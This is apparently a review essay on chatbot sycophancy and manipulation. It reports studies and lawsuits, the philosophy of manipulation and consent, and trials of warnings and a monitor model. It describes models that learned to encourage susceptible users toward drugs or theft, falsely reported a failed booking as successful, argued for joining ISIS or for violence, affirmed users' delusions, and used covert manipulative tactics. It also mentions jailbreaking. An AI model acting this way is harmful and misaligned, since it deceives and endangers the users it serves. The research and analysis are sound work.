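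A company that earns more when people keep talking to its chatbot also has a commercial reason to make it agreeable, just as the makers of companion apps have a reason to let their chatbots object when users say goodbye. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a loop in which agreement keeps a user talking, she reveals more about herself, and the system can use what she revealed to steer her. The paper presents this as a possibility to test, because no study has yet shown the whole loop.

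Some evidence suggests that developers can resist these pressures. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest barely changed the likelihood of distortion. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. The rate was 18 per cent when users pushed back and 9 per cent when they didn't. Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship problems. In a test built from conversations where earlier versions had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often on relationships as Opus 4.6. The two models also differed in other ways, so the new training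 may not explain all of the improvement.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the problem comes from this kind of training. They often measure sycophancy by how often a model changes its answer after a user disagrees. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that this measure mixes how much the user's claim influences the model with how strongly the model favored its original answer. Post-training changes the second far more than the first, so a model may change its answer more often without having become more sycophantic.

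### What models learn from gullible users

Training on user approval can produce worse behaviour than flattery, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained small models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users were tempted by drugs, violence or theft and approved of a chatbot that encouraged them to give in. The model almost always behaved well at first, but within a few rounds it was encouraging them. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to say that the booking had gone through.

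The researchers then made only a few of the simulated users susceptible. Even when these were just 2 per cent of users, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect this. Adding safety training helped only a little, and using another model to filter out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

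The model had an easy task because the descriptions of susceptible users hinted that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and real people don't come with such descriptions. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the model can't tell who wants flattery. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the reactions of simulated users and varied the share who secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault.

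The model became more likely to side with all users, rather than targeting particular ones. For each extra 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in training, the share of at-fault posters it told were in the right rose by 3 to 4 points. Asking for honesty made little difference. In the runs where validation-seekers made up a quarter or a half of users, endorsement rose by about 11 points among at-fault posters who asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 among those who made no request. The model still distinguished the two kinds of poster as well as before, but its threshold for agreeing was lower.

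When users stated what they wanted during training, the model mostly targeted those seeking validation, much as in the earlier study. Together, the results suggest that a model learns to single out susceptible users if it can identify them, and otherwise flatters users more broadly. Both studies used simulated users and small models, and neither shows a change in a real person's behaviour. But Zhang and colleagues also tested six publicly released models that other developers had trained for empathy. Five of them sided more often than the models they were built from with at-fault posters who had asked for honesty.

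### Will a model argue for harm if someone asks?

Training on approval can have this effect without any bad intention, but an operator can also tell a model to talk people into something harmful. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Attempt to Persuade Eval to test whether models refuse. It covers 600 claims, from harmless facts and opinions to conspiracy theories, escaping human control, and plainly harmful acts such as attacking strangers. The researchers tell one model to persuade a user of a claim. A second model plays the user, who starts out disbelieving the claim, and a third judges whether each message is an attempt at persuasion. Because the researchers don't measure whether the persuasion works, they can test subjects that would be unethical to try on people.

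Many leading models of the time often tried to persuade users, even towards acts that the models would have refused to help with directly. When a simulated user objected to joining the terrorist group ISIS, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested that peaceful methods might be too weak to end the injustices the user cared about. GPT-4o-mini presented random attacks with a wrench as a wake-up call to society. In other replies, the models refused. *Jailbreaking*, which means wording a request to get around a model's safeguards, made persuasion attempts more common.

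Those models are now well over a year old. Newer ones differ by developer. Costello and colleagues told four of them to promote conspiracy theories, and only GPT-5.2 mostly declined. This is a much milder test than terrorism, so it doesn't show that the other three would recruit for ISIS. Models can also use manipulative tactics without being told to, as Google DeepMind found when it gave Gemini 3 Pro only a covert goal.

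### People with a special mission

The most troubling conversations in the Claude study involved users who believed they had been chosen. In groups of severe cases, users said they were prophets, gods, time-travellers or "Galactic Commanders", and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "you're not crazy". The claims grew over dozens of exchanges, and users took each reply as more proof. In another group, users thought only they could awaken a conscious AI and gave themselves titles such as "Keeper". Claude often went along with this and told them how much it needed them.

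In that last group, the user and chatbot together created an extreme version of the rescuer role that a helpless chatbot can offer. Claude wrote the summaries of these groups, and Sharma and colleagues noticed during development that summaries didn't always match the conversations, so some details may be inaccurate.

Some users seem to have acted on such beliefs. Across about 50 cases of distorted belief, which also included conspiracies and imagined surveillance, people ended relationships, sent accusing messages or prepared public announcements. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended. They thought they were doing the right thing, so asking them whether they stood by their actions would not have revealed a problem.

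Doctors and journalists have described similar cases. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 article in the journal *JMIR Mental Health* on delusions that emerge from conversations with chatbots. *Position* (2026) discusses press reports in which chatbots kept affirming frightened, uncertain users instead of offering an ordinary explanation. A clinical report can document a patient's symptoms and history better than a transcript can, but a single case can't show whether the chatbot caused the delusion, worsened it or only supplied its subject. Researchers can test how a chatbot responds to a simulated user, as in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), but such tests can't show whether the conversation would make a real person ill.

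### The lawsuits over deaths

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, alleging that its chatbots had drawn him into a harmful relationship. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her case to go ahead. At that stage a court assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether the law would then provide a remedy, so the judge did not find that the chatbot had caused the death. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury weighed the evidence in those cases.

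Lawsuits against OpenAI have multiplied since August 2025, when the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed one alleging that ChatGPT became his closest confidant and helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports an allegation by the parents of a woman with epilepsy that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for coming off the medicine that kept her alive.

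Eight US states filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and private plaintiffs filed five more complaints in about the same week (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Not all of these concern deaths, and many of the states' claims resemble ones they had made against Meta over social media. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three suits that week, one over the death of a 15-year-old. In early December these were still allegations, as the suits were too recent to have come to trial.

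Even a verdict would only partly show whether someone acted against their own judgement, because a court can decide that a company's product or negligence caused the harm without settling that question. If the allegations about the woman with epilepsy are true, she may have followed the schedule because she thought it was sound medical advice. A teenager in despair may have had no settled judgement for a chatbot to override, or he may have wanted to live on most days but talked to the chatbot on a day when he didn't.

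## When is such influence wrong?

When a court awards damages over a chatbot, it has found that somebody was harmed, but influence can also wrong a person without harming them. Suppose the shift chatbot lies to Nadia about the consent form, and Owen is later glad that the nurse knows. Nadia can still complain about how the chatbot got the diagnosis out of her.

Most philosophers who write about manipulation think it is usually wrong but sometimes justified. They disagree about what counts as manipulation, why it is wrong and whether a machine can do it. Nearly all of their theories imply that the lie to Nadia is wrong, and few imply that an honest reminder of a duty is. It is much harder to judge open pleas, repeated requests and arguments that a system selects only because they work.

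### Three accounts and four chatbots

Four cases help to separate the theories:

- A clinic's chatbot reminds a father, who means to skip his son's hearing test to watch football, that he promised to take the boy. This is true, and he feels guilty and goes.
- The shift chatbot tells Nadia that staff must report colleagues' medical conditions. There is no such rule, but she believes it and reports Owen.
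- A companion chatbot tells a woman who is off to bed that it will be lonely without her, and she stays another half-hour.
- A chatbot uses accurate evidence to talk a man out of believing that NASA faked the moon landings.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, sorts most theories into three groups. Theories in the first group hold that manipulation *bypasses reason*. Taken literally, this means it produces behaviour without any deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. All four people above deliberate, however briefly, so on this reading none of the chatbots, including the one that lied, manipulated anybody.

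On a looser definition, manipulation is hidden influence. This covers the invented rule, because Nadia doesn't know what is really moving her, but not the lonely chatbot's plea if the woman can see that it is meant to keep her there. An even looser definition counts any non-rational influence. That covers the plea, but also the father's reminder, which worked partly through guilt, and many appeals to the Golden Rule, which rely on people imagining themselves on the receiving end.

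On the *trickery* account, which Noggle defended in 1996, a belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, attention or emotions fall short of these ideals. Nadia's belief in the rule falls short, but the father's guilt doesn't, because he did promise. The chatbot that claims to be lonely tricks the woman if she believes it, since an ordinary chatbot isn't running between messages. If she knows this and stays only because leaving at that point feels rude, she hasn't been tricked. The Nadia who typed "epilepsy" at the sixth request wasn't tricked either, because she believed nothing false.

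Supporters of this account disagree about whose standard makes a reason or a belief faulty. Claudia Mills thinks a manipulator must know that the reasons he offers are bad, while Jason Hanna's test is whether they are in fact bad. A chatbot that repeats a false claim from its training data might count as manipulating by Hanna's standard but not by Mills's. Mills's standard is also hard to apply to a system that may not know anything in the relevant sense.

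The third account treats manipulation as *pressure* that falls short of coercion. In an example that Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King published in 1986, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. This account covers the worn-down Nadia and the lonely chatbot, but not the invented rule if Nadia follows it without reluctance. The father had reason to feel guilty whether or not the chatbot spoke, so a single reminder adds no pressure. Reminding him every ten minutes would be pressure, even if everything the chatbot said was true.

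| Is it manipulation? | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reminder to the father | No | No | Only if it keeps repeating |
| Invented workplace rule | Yes | Yes | Only if she is reluctant |
| "I'll be lonely" | Only if she can't see its purpose | Only if she believes it or pities it | Yes |
| Accurate case against the moon theory | Only if it hides that it is trying to persuade him | No | No |

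Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure would cover more cases, but it wouldn't explain what the two have in common. Noggle proposed in 2025 that both work by inducing mistakes, because acting against one's better judgement is a mistake, just like holding a false belief. This fits the deceived Nadia and the worn-down Nadia very well, but it fits less well when giving in is sensible. For example, a parent who buys a phone after a week of nagging may have correctly decided that peace is worth the money.

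Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition of manipulation will work. He thinks influences resemble clear cases of manipulation to varying degrees, for example by exploiting a weakness or being hard to see through, with no sharp boundary. If he is right, there is no single correct count of how often a chatbot manipulates people.

### Usually wrong, sometimes justified

Suppose an FBI interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Few people would say he should have let it explode, so manipulation can't always be wrong on balance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two weaker positions. If manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, it always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it, so the interrogator should still prefer an honest method that works as well. If it is *prima facie* wrong, there is a presumption against it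 that some situations cancel entirely, as with a feint in football or a film meant to make people cry.

Marcia Baron argues that manipulation is not wrong at all in some settings, and that in others it counts against an act without always being decisive. This seems the most sensible position, and it explains why the setting of a conversation matters. A user who asks a companion app to play a jealous, clinging character has agreed to some pleading, but a user whose budgeting app starts to plead with her has not.

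Harm can't fully explain why manipulation is wrong, because people object to it even when it benefits them. Mills says that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", choosing whichever ones move the target. Massimo Renzo adds that a manipulator uses the target's own reasoning to serve someone else's ends. Sophie Gibert, by contrast, argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. In the case of the invented rule, that could be Owen's right to privacy. It is harder to name a right that the lonely chatbot infringes. If it infringes none, either its plea is not wrong or Gibert's account is incomplete.

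Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because it often makes social life easier, as when a host puts an insecure guest at ease. Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than we usually apply to people. Both may be right, since a host's small manipulation affects one guest who knows him, whereas a chatbot can repeat the same tactic with millions of people.

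### The argument from autonomy

The most common explanation of the wrong is that manipulation undermines autonomy, a person's ability to run her own life. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, consider this a deeper harm of online manipulation than any financial loss. The argument has three premises:

1. People have authority over their own conduct.
2. To use that authority, they need a working capacity to judge.
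3. Manipulation and pressure impair that capacity.

If all three are true, manipulation and pressure interfere with something that belongs to the person, whether or not she ends up better off.

One objection to the first premise is that some judgements are badly mistaken. A man who has decided, after weeks with a chatbot, that he is a prophet may be about to leave his family. Defenders of the premise can reply that the authority to decide doesn't depend on deciding well, just as citizens who vote foolishly keep the right to vote. But that authority doesn't extend to violating other people's rights. The interrogator may trick the terrorist because lives are at stake, not because the terrorist's judgement is poor.

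The objection is harder to answer when the person would mainly hurt herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but feels tempted to go back, so a friend manipulates her into staying away. The manipulation protects the woman's considered judgement from a passing temptation, so it looks more like support for her autonomy than an attack on it. A defender of the argument can say that the friend undermined her autonomy briefly but strengthened it overall. That would explain why the friend may have been right to act, even though honest encouragement would have been better.

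The second premise can lead to paternalism. If authority depends on the capacity to judge, people who judge badly seem to have less authority, and someone cleverer may offer to decide for them. Sarah Skwire has a similar worry about *Phishing for Phools*, a book on deceptive marketing by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller. She suspects that they call some sales practices manipulative mainly because they find the customers' choices irrational. The premise is less likely to lead to paternalism if it requires only a modest capacity, which nearly every adult has, and gives everyone above that level the same authority. A manipulator then stops a person from using her authority, but she still has as much of it as before.

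Critics of the third premise say that all influence shapes judgement. Patients seem more willing to have an operation if they hear that 90 per cent survive it than if they hear that 10 per cent die, and a surgeon has to mention one figure first. A chatbot also has to put something first. But the fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't excuse deliberately exploiting it. The encyclopedia entry compares such influence to the jostling in a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into one another. A man who uses the crush to knock a rival out of the door, so that the rival is late for a job interview, still acts wrongly.

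Sarah Buss raises the more serious objection that a manipulator leaves the choice to his target and usually relies on her to make it. Renzo, who does think manipulation is wrong, agrees that it exploits a person's reasoning instead of switching it off. The story of Nadia supports them, because she kept her capacity to judge throughout. She reasoned well from a false premise when the chatbot lied to her, and when it wore her down, she judged correctly but acted against her judgement.

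Taken literally, then, the third premise applies only to tactics such as gaslighting, which makes people doubt their own judgement, and perhaps to months of flattery. To cover the other tactics, it should be reworded: manipulation and pressure stop a person's conduct from following her informed judgement, either by giving her false information or by getting her to act without her own approval. The argument still works with this premise, and it no longer implies that influence is wrong just because it changes what somebody thinks.

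Buss also points out that people value some manipulation, especially in courtship. This is a problem only for the view that all manipulation is wrong, and Baron's position allows that some may not be.

### When does a duty give a reason?

Much role-based pressure involves no lie, because people do have duties as parents, employees and friends. An appeal to a role gives someone a real reason only if the role exists, she has accepted it and it requires the act. Nadia accepted her job at the warehouse, but the job doesn't require her to report Owen's diagnosis. Milgram's participants had agreed to help with a study of memory, but it is hard to see how that could oblige them to shock a man who had stopped responding.

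Philosophers disagree about whether a person must have accepted a role to be bound by its duties. Michael Hardimon's article "Role Obligations" (1994) started much of this debate. As Simmons summarises it, Hardimon defines a role obligation as a moral requirement that comes with an institutional role and depends on what the role is for. Such roles include citizen, bus driver and sister. On what Hardimon calls the standard view, people acquire the duties of a job by signing up for it, while duties from roles they never chose are doubtful at best.

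Hardimon thinks the standard view gives a distorted picture of morality and leaves out something vital even about jobs. In *External Justifications and Institutional Roles* (1996), Simmons replies that a version of the view is true, and that this is why it became standard.

Suppose a chatbot tells a woman that a good sister would lend her brother money. She didn't choose to be his sister. If Simmons is right, being his sister doesn't in itself oblige her to do anything, although a promise to him might. If Hardimon is right, it may well oblige her, and she then has to ask whether lending money is part of a sister's role. Either way, the chatbot's appeal to what "a good sister" would do doesn't settle whether she should lend the money.

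Moreau explains in *Morality and Role Obligations* that moral theory today usually starts from what people owe one another as people, regardless of any earlier relationship. Duties that arise from a relationship don't fit easily into that approach. This may be partly why people often find it hard to say where such duties stop, which makes them easy to exaggerate.

The father has a real duty on either view, because he took on the care of his son and made a promise. But that duty can be outweighed, for example if he had to stay with another child in hospital, and it doesn't justify every way of invoking it. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship between the parties. A clinic's chatbot may remind a father about an appointment, since patients expect that from a clinic. If it also used the missed test to make him feel like a bad husband,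 it would go beyond those terms.

### Can a user owe a chatbot anything?

The lonely chatbot differs from the others because it appeals to a duty towards itself. The argument against such a duty is that we can owe company only to someone whose life goes worse without it. A chatbot's remark about loneliness is poor evidence that it would be worse off, because its developers could make the same model cheerful about goodbyes. In the month-long trial of a friendly model, researchers increased and decreased such expressions of feeling as they chose.

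*The Ethics of Generative AI* (Klenk, 2025) argues that generative AI lets people experience technology as if it were human. This could explain why a user feels that she is abandoning someone, but it does not show that she is.

If some AI systems have experiences that can go well or badly, users may owe them what people owe any creature that can suffer, such as not tormenting it for fun. A user's promise to come back to a chatbot might also be binding, much as many people think they should keep a promise to someone who has died, even though the dead person will never know.

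Even if this is right, the woman can go to bed without first settling whether machines have feelings. Neither a duty not to torment the lonely chatbot nor a promise to return tomorrow would require her to keep it company tonight. If a company did build a system that suffered whenever a customer logged off, the company would be the first to blame for the suffering. People may have other reasons to be polite to chatbots, such as not wanting to become rude, but those reasons are not obligations to the chatbot.

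### Can a system with no aims manipulate?

Many accounts of manipulation require an intention, and it isn't clear that chatbots have any. One could conclude that they never manipulate anyone, or do so only in a loose sense. One could also trace the manipulation to a designer who took too little care to prevent it. The same problem arises with people. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan doesn't consciously intend to make them feel guilty, but she is plausibly manipulating them.

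Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally hidden influence, which the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits a secret instruction in a system prompt to push one product, but it fits poorly with flattery that emerges from training on users' approval, because perhaps nobody planned the flattery or meant to hide it.

In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) objects to the view that manipulation must be hidden, because it can be completely open. He borrows Anne Barnhill's example of a father who repeatedly tells his adult daughter how sick with fear her parents will be if she visits New York. She may know exactly what he is doing, but she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. If manipulation had to be hidden, it would stop being manipulation once the victim saw through it. Klenk thinks this puts the burden on the wrong person, since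 victims would seem obliged to become more alert while manipulators carried on as before.

Someone who gives in to an open guilt trip may have been able to refuse and still have a fair complaint about how the other person got her to agree. A defender of the hidden-influence view can answer that the daughter either could not resist, in which case her father coerced her, or could resist and simply acted on a bad reason. But this answer doesn't explain why people resent open guilt trips.

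Klenk proposes a different test, under which someone acts manipulatively if he tries to get a person to do, think or feel something by a certain method and disregards whether the method shows her any reasons she has for it. The later *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) extends this test from aims to functions, so that a system with no aims of its own can manipulate. Some websites, for example, automatically test several designs and adopt whichever sells most. The owner may never learn why the winning design works, and may not have meant to trick anyone. The design can still be manipulative, since it was selected because it sells, not because it shows customers a reason to buy. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) applies the same reasoning to a video recommender that selects whatever keeps people watching.

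Some chatbots fit this description closely. Hackenburg and colleagues had a second model pick the draft replies most likely to change people's minds. A selected reply might be accurate and relevant, but the system didn't select it for those qualities. On Klenk's view, this would be manipulation. He says the same of Moti Gorin's example of a politician who uses rational arguments only because they win votes. By this standard, two chatbots could talk the man out of his moon theory in the same words and only one of them would be manipulating him, because the words were selected for different reasons.

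Developers were already training chatbots on people's approval in 2024, when Klenk wrote that chatbots such as ChatGPT could not yet adjust their output to pursue anything except predicting text. This training rewards a reply because people like it, which is different from rewarding it because it shows them a good reason.

Klenk's view is weak because it covers so much. He accepts that it makes much ordinary selling manipulative, and he doubts that most machines can aim to reveal reasons. He replies that manipulation isn't wrong by definition, but then calling a chatbot manipulative doesn't tell us whether to object. We still need something like the argument from autonomy to decide that. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk says that avoiding an overly broad label for generative AI remains a key challenge.

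His test can still help people who build these systems. For a meditation app, they can ask whether they would have kept the push notifications even if these gave users no reason to meditate. For a chatbot, they could compare its reply with the one they would have chosen to help the user see her reasons.

The wording of a message doesn't by itself show whether it is manipulative. As Klenk observes, "you promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or of an innocent conversation. The clinic's reminder could match a guilt trip word for word. Researchers who count cues such as appeals to guilt, as Google DeepMind did, can therefore find replies that deserve a closer look, but they can't tell from the count which of those replies manipulated anyone.

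### Is giving in a form of consent?

Nadia was worn down, but nobody threatened her, and she typed the diagnosis herself. Her agreement couldn't have made the disclosure right, because only Owen could consent to sharing his secret. It is harder to judge whether agreement makes the result right when people give up something of their own. Suppose a companion app asks a user for access to her photographs, and she says no five times, then taps "Allow" the sixth time.

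Reluctant agreement is easy to obtain. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, Sommers and Bohns (2019) asked people in a laboratory to unlock their phones and hand them to an experimenter, who would search through them while the owners waited in another room. In the first study, 100 of 103 people did so. Most people in a separate group, who only read a description of the request, thought a reasonable person would refuse. People who faced the real request also felt less free to refuse than the other group expected to feel.

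In a second study, the experimenter told people they had the right to refuse. This didn't significantly reduce the number who agreed, and it didn't make them feel freer. Sommers and Bohns conclude that people comply for social reasons and not because they lack information. A person can know she is allowed to refuse and still find it very awkward to do so.

The research concerned American police searches, which are legal without a warrant if the person freely agrees. Judges tend to look for obvious signs of force, such as a drawn gun or a command, and assume that someone who heard a polite question felt free to refuse. Sommers and Bohns (2024), in *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, extended the research to other types of search and other groups of people. Anyone who reads a chat log afterwards may make the same error as those judges, because the log records six courteous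 questions and an answer but not how it felt to keep refusing.

These experiments don't show how many people acted against their own judgement. The researchers compared two groups and didn't first ask the people they approached whether they wanted to keep their phones private, so some may not have minded. The experimenter was also standing in front of them, and refusing a chatbot is probably easier, at least for people who don't feel close to it.

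The user's tap on "Allow" arguably counts as consent, because she knew what she was agreeing to and could have closed the app. If reluctance alone invalidated an agreement, people could hardly make ordinary compromises, such as lending a car to a persistent friend. The opposing argument is that consent is supposed to express what a person is willing to permit, and a yes that comes from exhaustion may show only that refusing had become more unpleasant than agreeing. Many medical ethicists hold that manipulation can make a patient's consent invalid, though they disagree about which kinds of influence are manipulative.

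The weight an operator gives a user's agreement should depend on what she gives up and what she has already said. If she agrees the first time an app asks for something minor, the operator can reasonably take her at her word, even if she felt a little awkward. If she refuses five times and then agrees without any new reason to change her mind, the operator already knows what she decided and can't fairly count only the sixth answer.

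## What reduces the effect, and what do the rules forbid?

Developers have little reason to make an app stop asking after one refusal if repeated requests get users to give permission. A warning might help users resist, a second program might intervene, or a law or the developer's own rules might restrict the app. In trials from 2026, telling people that a chatbot might be trying to persuade them cut its effect on their opinions by about half, while telling them only that it was an AI made no difference. The European Union bans some manipulation, but only where it causes or is likely to cause significant harm, so the ban doesn't cover most guilt trips and nagging.

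### A warning that changed nothing

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested how to finish their sentences and leaned towards one answer. The assistant changed both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

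Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues at Cornell Tech followed this up with two experiments, published in March 2026, on 2,582 people writing about societal issues. According to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, people's attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions moved people more than ready-made arguments did.

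The researchers warned some participants about the assistant beforehand and told others afterwards that it had been biased. Neither message significantly reduced the shift in participants' attitudes. The researchers had based both messages on ones in real AI products, according to Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*.

One explanation is that people were writing the biased views themselves, and expressing a view can lead a person to adopt it. This can't be the full explanation, because attitudes also shifted among people who used none of the suggested text. Participants also tended not to see the suggestions as biased. A half-finished sentence looks like help with typing, so someone warned about bias may look for an argument to resist and not find one.

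### Telling people what the chatbot wants

A chatbot that argues for a policy is easier to recognise as a persuader. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults each discuss one of 60 policy issues with such a chatbot. It followed the most persuasive instructions from the opinion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which were to use facts and evidence and not to reveal its goal. Only the notice on the screen varied between groups. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent AI label, and the third saw the label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would take and the order to hide its aim.

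| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's side (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

Almost everyone who saw only the label (98 per cent) remembered it. But the label gave them no new information, because at least 98 per cent of every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI. Those who read the instructions argued back more, rated the conversation as more manipulative and felt colder towards the chatbot, though they were no angrier.

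A warning can reduce a chatbot's influence on people's views without revealing which side it will argue. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before the conversation, some participants read a short paragraph explaining that developers and others can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48 per cent. In the second experiment, some participants were also told which side the chatbot would argue, which had no detectable added benefit.

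The reductions were modest in absolute terms, at 1.8 points out of 100 in the first experiment and a little over 3 in the second. The 48 per cent figure comes from comparing each reduction with how far people moved without a warning, and that movement varied greatly by topic. Part of it may have been regression to the mean, because the chatbot nearly always argued against a participant's starting view. If so, the warning removed an even larger share of the actual persuasion.

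The warning didn't significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI as a whole. The first experiment measured more than what people said, because its outcome included a choice between two organisations to receive a $100 donation.

Both trials measured people's views right after the conversation, so we don't know whether the protection would last a month or carry over to the next chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think it may weaken as people get used to the notice. On the other hand, their participants had to stay for at least two rounds, while some people outside a study would read the card and leave.

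### Why a chatbot's aim matters more than its identity

A person can know that she is talking to a machine without knowing why it is telling her something. Nadia knew that the shift chatbot was a machine, so a label saying "AI" would have given her no reason to check the story about the consent form. She would have had a reason if she had known that the chatbot was trying to get Owen's diagnosis out of her. Similarly, in the dice experiment by Leib and colleagues, learning that an AI had written the advice to lie made no difference.

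A "Sponsored" label had little effect on the book shoppers, which is harder to explain because the label does reveal a commercial interest. Perhaps disclosure works better when people can think of counterarguments, which is easier for someone discussing housing policy than for a shopper considering a book she hasn't read.

An accuracy requirement avoids this problem because it restricts the chatbot, so the listener doesn't have to do anything. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, it cut the promotion of conspiracy theories by about two-thirds.

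Warnings can also make people dismiss good arguments along with bad ones. The chatbot in the UK trial was instructed to argue from evidence, so some people who moved less may have dismissed sound reasons. Suppose the shift chatbot had announced its aim and then told Nadia the truth about Owen and the forklift. If the announcement had made her ignore what it said, she would have kept her first judgement, and somebody might have been killed. A smaller change of opinion therefore doesn't prove that people are judging better for themselves. Orchinik and Rand likewise want future work to make people more discerning instead of more sceptical of everything.

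### Training, pauses and a watchdog

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a game to teach people how language models persuade. Players take the part of a model in training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers and choose replies that a reward model scores highly. Players also write persuasive messages and learn how models use emotional appeals.

The 274 participants either played the game or watched a video about the history of AI. Each then met one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one asked for money for no particular cause, and one recommended hotels. The odds of being persuaded were 42 per cent lower for people who had played the game, a result that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045). Participants met the chatbot soon after the game, so the study doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

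The game may have made people more discerning. Among those who agreed to pay, players gave more than non-players to the charity ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot without a cause ($43 against $61). But these averages leave out everyone who refused. They are also surprisingly high for people earning $12 an hour, which suggests that participants weren't spending their own money.

Recognising a tactic may not be enough to resist it. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites five earlier studies, with 7,286 people in total, in which training against emotional manipulation made people better at identifying it. The training did not make them better at telling truth from falsehood unless they were also reminded to consider accuracy.

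Their own experiment tested whether a second AI could help during the conversation. 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip and do research for a work presentation. The chatbot followed a script of manipulative moves, such as flattery, favouring a brand and claiming human feelings. For four of the five groups, a separate model monitored the conversation and appeared as an animated dog. Two of these groups got a briefing on manipulative tactics beforehand, and the other two got a warning whenever the dog detected one. In one group of each pair, the dog also asked people to write a response.

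| Safeguard | Complied with the manipulative recommendations |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Live warning | 53.7% |
| Live warning and a written response | 63.0% |

Only the live warning on its own significantly reduced compliance. The advance briefings did not, with or without the written response. The written response, meant to make people stop and think before they acted, added no clear benefit, but with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed one. A day's delay before a bank transfer might also do more than a written response, because it gives the person time to ask somebody else.

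Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative reply. Participants flagged flattery only 4 per cent of the time, although they complied with it more than with any other tactic. The live warnings reduced compliance without making people flag more, so researchers who tested safeguards only by asking people whether they noticed anything would have missed the one that worked.

Another person or AI can also disagree with the one applying pressure, as the sceptical AI companion did in Sasaki and Inaba's experiment and the defiant "teachers" did in Milgram's. A user could ask a second chatbot to argue the other side, provided its operator doesn't share the first operator's aim.

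### What helps against pressure?

Most of these safeguards work by giving people information, which is what Nadia lacks in the case where she is deceived. A briefing beforehand also made the secretaries in Figueiredo and colleagues' telephone experiment much less likely to give away the secret.

The Nadia who was worn down already had all the information, and she probably knew that the chatbot wanted an answer. Reminding her that she could refuse might not have helped either, judging by Sommers and Bohns's phone-search experiments. A notice about the chatbot's aim might give someone the courage to refuse, but none of these trials tested such a notice against repeated requests.

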